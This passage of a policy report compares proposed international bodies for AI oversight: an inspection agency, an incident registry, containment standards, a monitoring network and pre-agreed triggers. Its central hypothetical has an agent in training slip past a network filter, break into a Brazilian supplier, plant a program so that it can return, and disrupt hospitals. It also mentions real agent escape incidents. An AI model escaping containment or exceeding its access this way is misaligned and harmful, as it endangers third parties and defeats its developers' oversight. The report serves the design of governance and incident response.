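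An inspection agency could obtain information that companies did not volunteer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national rules requiring companies to report large training runs in advance and data centres to report how they used their chips. An International AI Agency would then check that each country enforced such rules, and would eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members benefit from the technology. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips.

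The chip supply chain makes this more plausible. Belfield notes that each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His plan also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. If better methods let developers train dangerous models on far fewer chips, inspectors would be watching the wrong places. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

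According to Hatz's review, the common objections to an "IAEA for AI" are that software, unlike uranium, spreads easily and is hard to monitor, that AI changes faster than institutions do, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree about its danger the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. One reply in the same literature is that verification might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips, which are physical and scarce. This answers the objection about spread and monitoring better than it answers the other three.

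A more basic difficulty is getting the United States and China to comply. Withholding chips would put pressure on countries that import them, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and build many of the frontier models. China might also see the arrangement much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. An agency could overcome this only if Washington and Beijing each wanted inspections of the other enough to accept them at home.

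In October 2026, scientists calling for stronger regulation proposed a narrower body. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for international standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities, and a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually be public. New frontier models would at first be *air-gapped*, meaning cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. The scientists argued that the summer's incidents had shown that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may be enough for reporting inside Europe, but it does not oblige anyone to warn countries elsewhere, such as Australia or Brazil.

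OpenAI said that its own stricter containment standards, which stopped short of a complete air gap, had caused significant costs and delays. With a complete air gap, agents that will eventually work on the internet would need a realistic imitation of it to train in.

The most far-reaching proposal is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Under the proposal, countries and companies would form a network under the UN or a similar body to share information on model capabilities and incidents and test frontier models together. Experts would discuss routine risks, and senior government leaders would discuss the gravest ones.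 In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or halt a deployment.

This is the only one of the five proposals to include a joint emergency halt. The reason given is that no country can contain a fast-moving danger alone, and existing bodies cannot quickly order a stop. The proposal would start from a General Assembly mandate, which can't compel a state to shut down a laboratory, so that power would have to come from later treaties. The United States would probably refuse to sign them, since it objected to the much weaker UN AI Panel.

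### One escape under six arrangements

To illustrate how much the differences matter, consider a hypothetical case in which an American developer is training an unreleased agent. The first few hours and the date of disclosure are based on OpenAI's incident of 20 September, and the rest is invented.

- **Day 0, 09:00.** The agent gets past a network filter, breaks into a Brazilian software supplier and leaves a program there so that it can return.
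- **Day 0, 09:15.** The developer's monitoring system raises an alert.
- **Day 0, 11:45.** Staff stop the training run.
- **Day 2.** Investigators identify the Brazilian supplier from the logs.
- **Day 4.** The program spreads to hospitals that use the supplier's software, and their systems start to fail.
- **Day 5.** The developer publishes a report.

The developer first knows whom to warn on day 2, and Brazil needs the warning by day 4. The table assumes that the registry and the monitoring network both adopt New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from the first alert, and that the developer shares nothing voluntarily before then.

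| Arrangement | First outside body to learn | When Brazil hears | Who could order a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in force in 2026 | The EU's AI Office, by day 5, if its rules apply | Day 5, from the news | The developer |
| Two assessment bodies | Both, on day 5, from the news | Day 5, from the news | The developer |
| Oxford design | The panel, on day 5, from the news | Day 5, from the news | The developer |
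| Inspection agency | The agency, on day 5, from the news | Day 5, from the news | US regulators |
| Containment and incident registry | The registry, on day 3 | Day 3, if staff may pass on the report at once | The independent overseer, if governments give it the power |
| Monitoring network | Member governments, on day 3 | Day 3 | Member governments jointly |

The assessment bodies would not help the hospitals, since their work would begin on day 5 at the earliest. If an Oxford working group worked as fast as the UN AI Panel did on its Hugging Face brief, it would publish its draft around day 70, in time to influence how other companies train their agents. The annual assessment might come as much as a year later, and the broad UN assessment some years after that.

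The inspection agency does surprisingly badly. It would have known about the training run in advance, but a data centre's usage records look the same whether or not an agent has broken into a supplier in Brazil. With the IAEA's right of access at 24 hours' notice, inspectors could arrive on day 6 and read the logs. By about the second week they could tell other governments whether the developer's account was true, which none of the other bodies is designed to do. The agency could warn Brazil in time only if developers had a separate duty to report incidents.

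The registry could give Brazil a day's notice, but only if the registry's staff may share a report that is still confidential. If the containment standard worked, the agent would never have reached Brazil and the staff would have nothing to report. The monitoring network could pass on the same warning. A joint halt would take longer. The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency 30 days later. At that pace, a committee that heard of the escape on day 3 would order a halt on day 33.

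In this case the developer stopped the run before lunch on day 0, so nobody needed the power to halt it. That power would matter if the developer refused to stop, or if other companies were training agents with the same flaw.

If the developer's monitoring misses the escape, none of the six arrangements gives any warning before the hospitals fail on day 4, and afterwards nobody knows the cause. The registry could help if it also took reports from victims. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization can ask a government about an outbreak reported by someone else, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. A registry with the same right could send the hospitals' records to every frontier developer on day 4 and ask each to search its logs. If one of them found a match, Brazil would know the source on day 5. OpenAI took four days to identify its agents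 after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Pre-agreed triggers

Brazil loses its one day of notice if officials first have to discuss whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. A *pre-agreed trigger* settles that question in advance. It specifies an observation, who confirms it, the response, and the deadline. It should also specify how the response ends.

The International Health Regulations require governments to report even one case of four diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and they must report the outbreak if the answer to any two is yes.

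A trigger can also bring back sanctions. The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran deal let any party to the deal complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The trigger removed the delay but could not make the response effective. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and Iran still did not let inspectors back to its most important sites.

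The table gives possible triggers for the proposed AI bodies. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Body | What the trigger would name | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment panel | An openly downloadable model completes a named attack test | A public brief within 14 days |
| Inspection agency | An undeclared training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a refusal to admit inspectors | A special inspection within 24 hours, then a report to the agency's board |
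| Incident registry | An agent enters an outside system without permission | Notice to the affected government within 24 hours of identifying the victim |
| Monitoring network | Agents from two developers escape in the same way | A seven-day halt to similar training, unless members vote to lift it |

Governments have barely started setting triggers for AI. Jackson and colleagues trace the effort to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement alongside the companies' commitments. They compare this effort to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than just something to manage. Those treaties ban physical things that inspectors can recognise, whereas an AI trigger would usually depend on a test result, and companies could dispute how the test was run.

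States resist triggers mainly because they want to decide for themselves when the time comes. Even in NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, each member takes only "such action as it deems necessary". An AI trigger that required a halt would also hurt the United States and China far more than countries with no frontier developers, and each of the two would worry that the other might train in secret. Admitting that a trigger had been met could reveal what a military or intelligence model can do. A fixed threshold can also be treated as permission, because a company just below it can claim that its model is safe.

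The delay caused by false alarms is easier to estimate. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous models, 27% of the alarms were true. If each alarm led to a seven-day halt, companies would stop for about 26 days for every true alarm (7 / 0.27). If the trigger also required a second, independent test, 87% of alarms would be true and the figure would fall to about eight days. The second test would miss some dangerous models, but a government that would reject a trigger causing 26 days of halts might accept one causing eight.

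Russia and Iran accepted the sanctions trigger in 2015 because it came with the lifting of sanctions. An AI trigger would probably also have to come with something its members wanted, such as early access to security fixes. Governments could more easily start with triggers that require only a message, because a false alarm would take a few officials an hour and the sender would keep control of its own laboratories. The United States and China have to define an incident for their new channel anyway. They could begin by agreeing that each will call the other within 24 hours of learning that an agent developed on its territory has entered a system in the other country.
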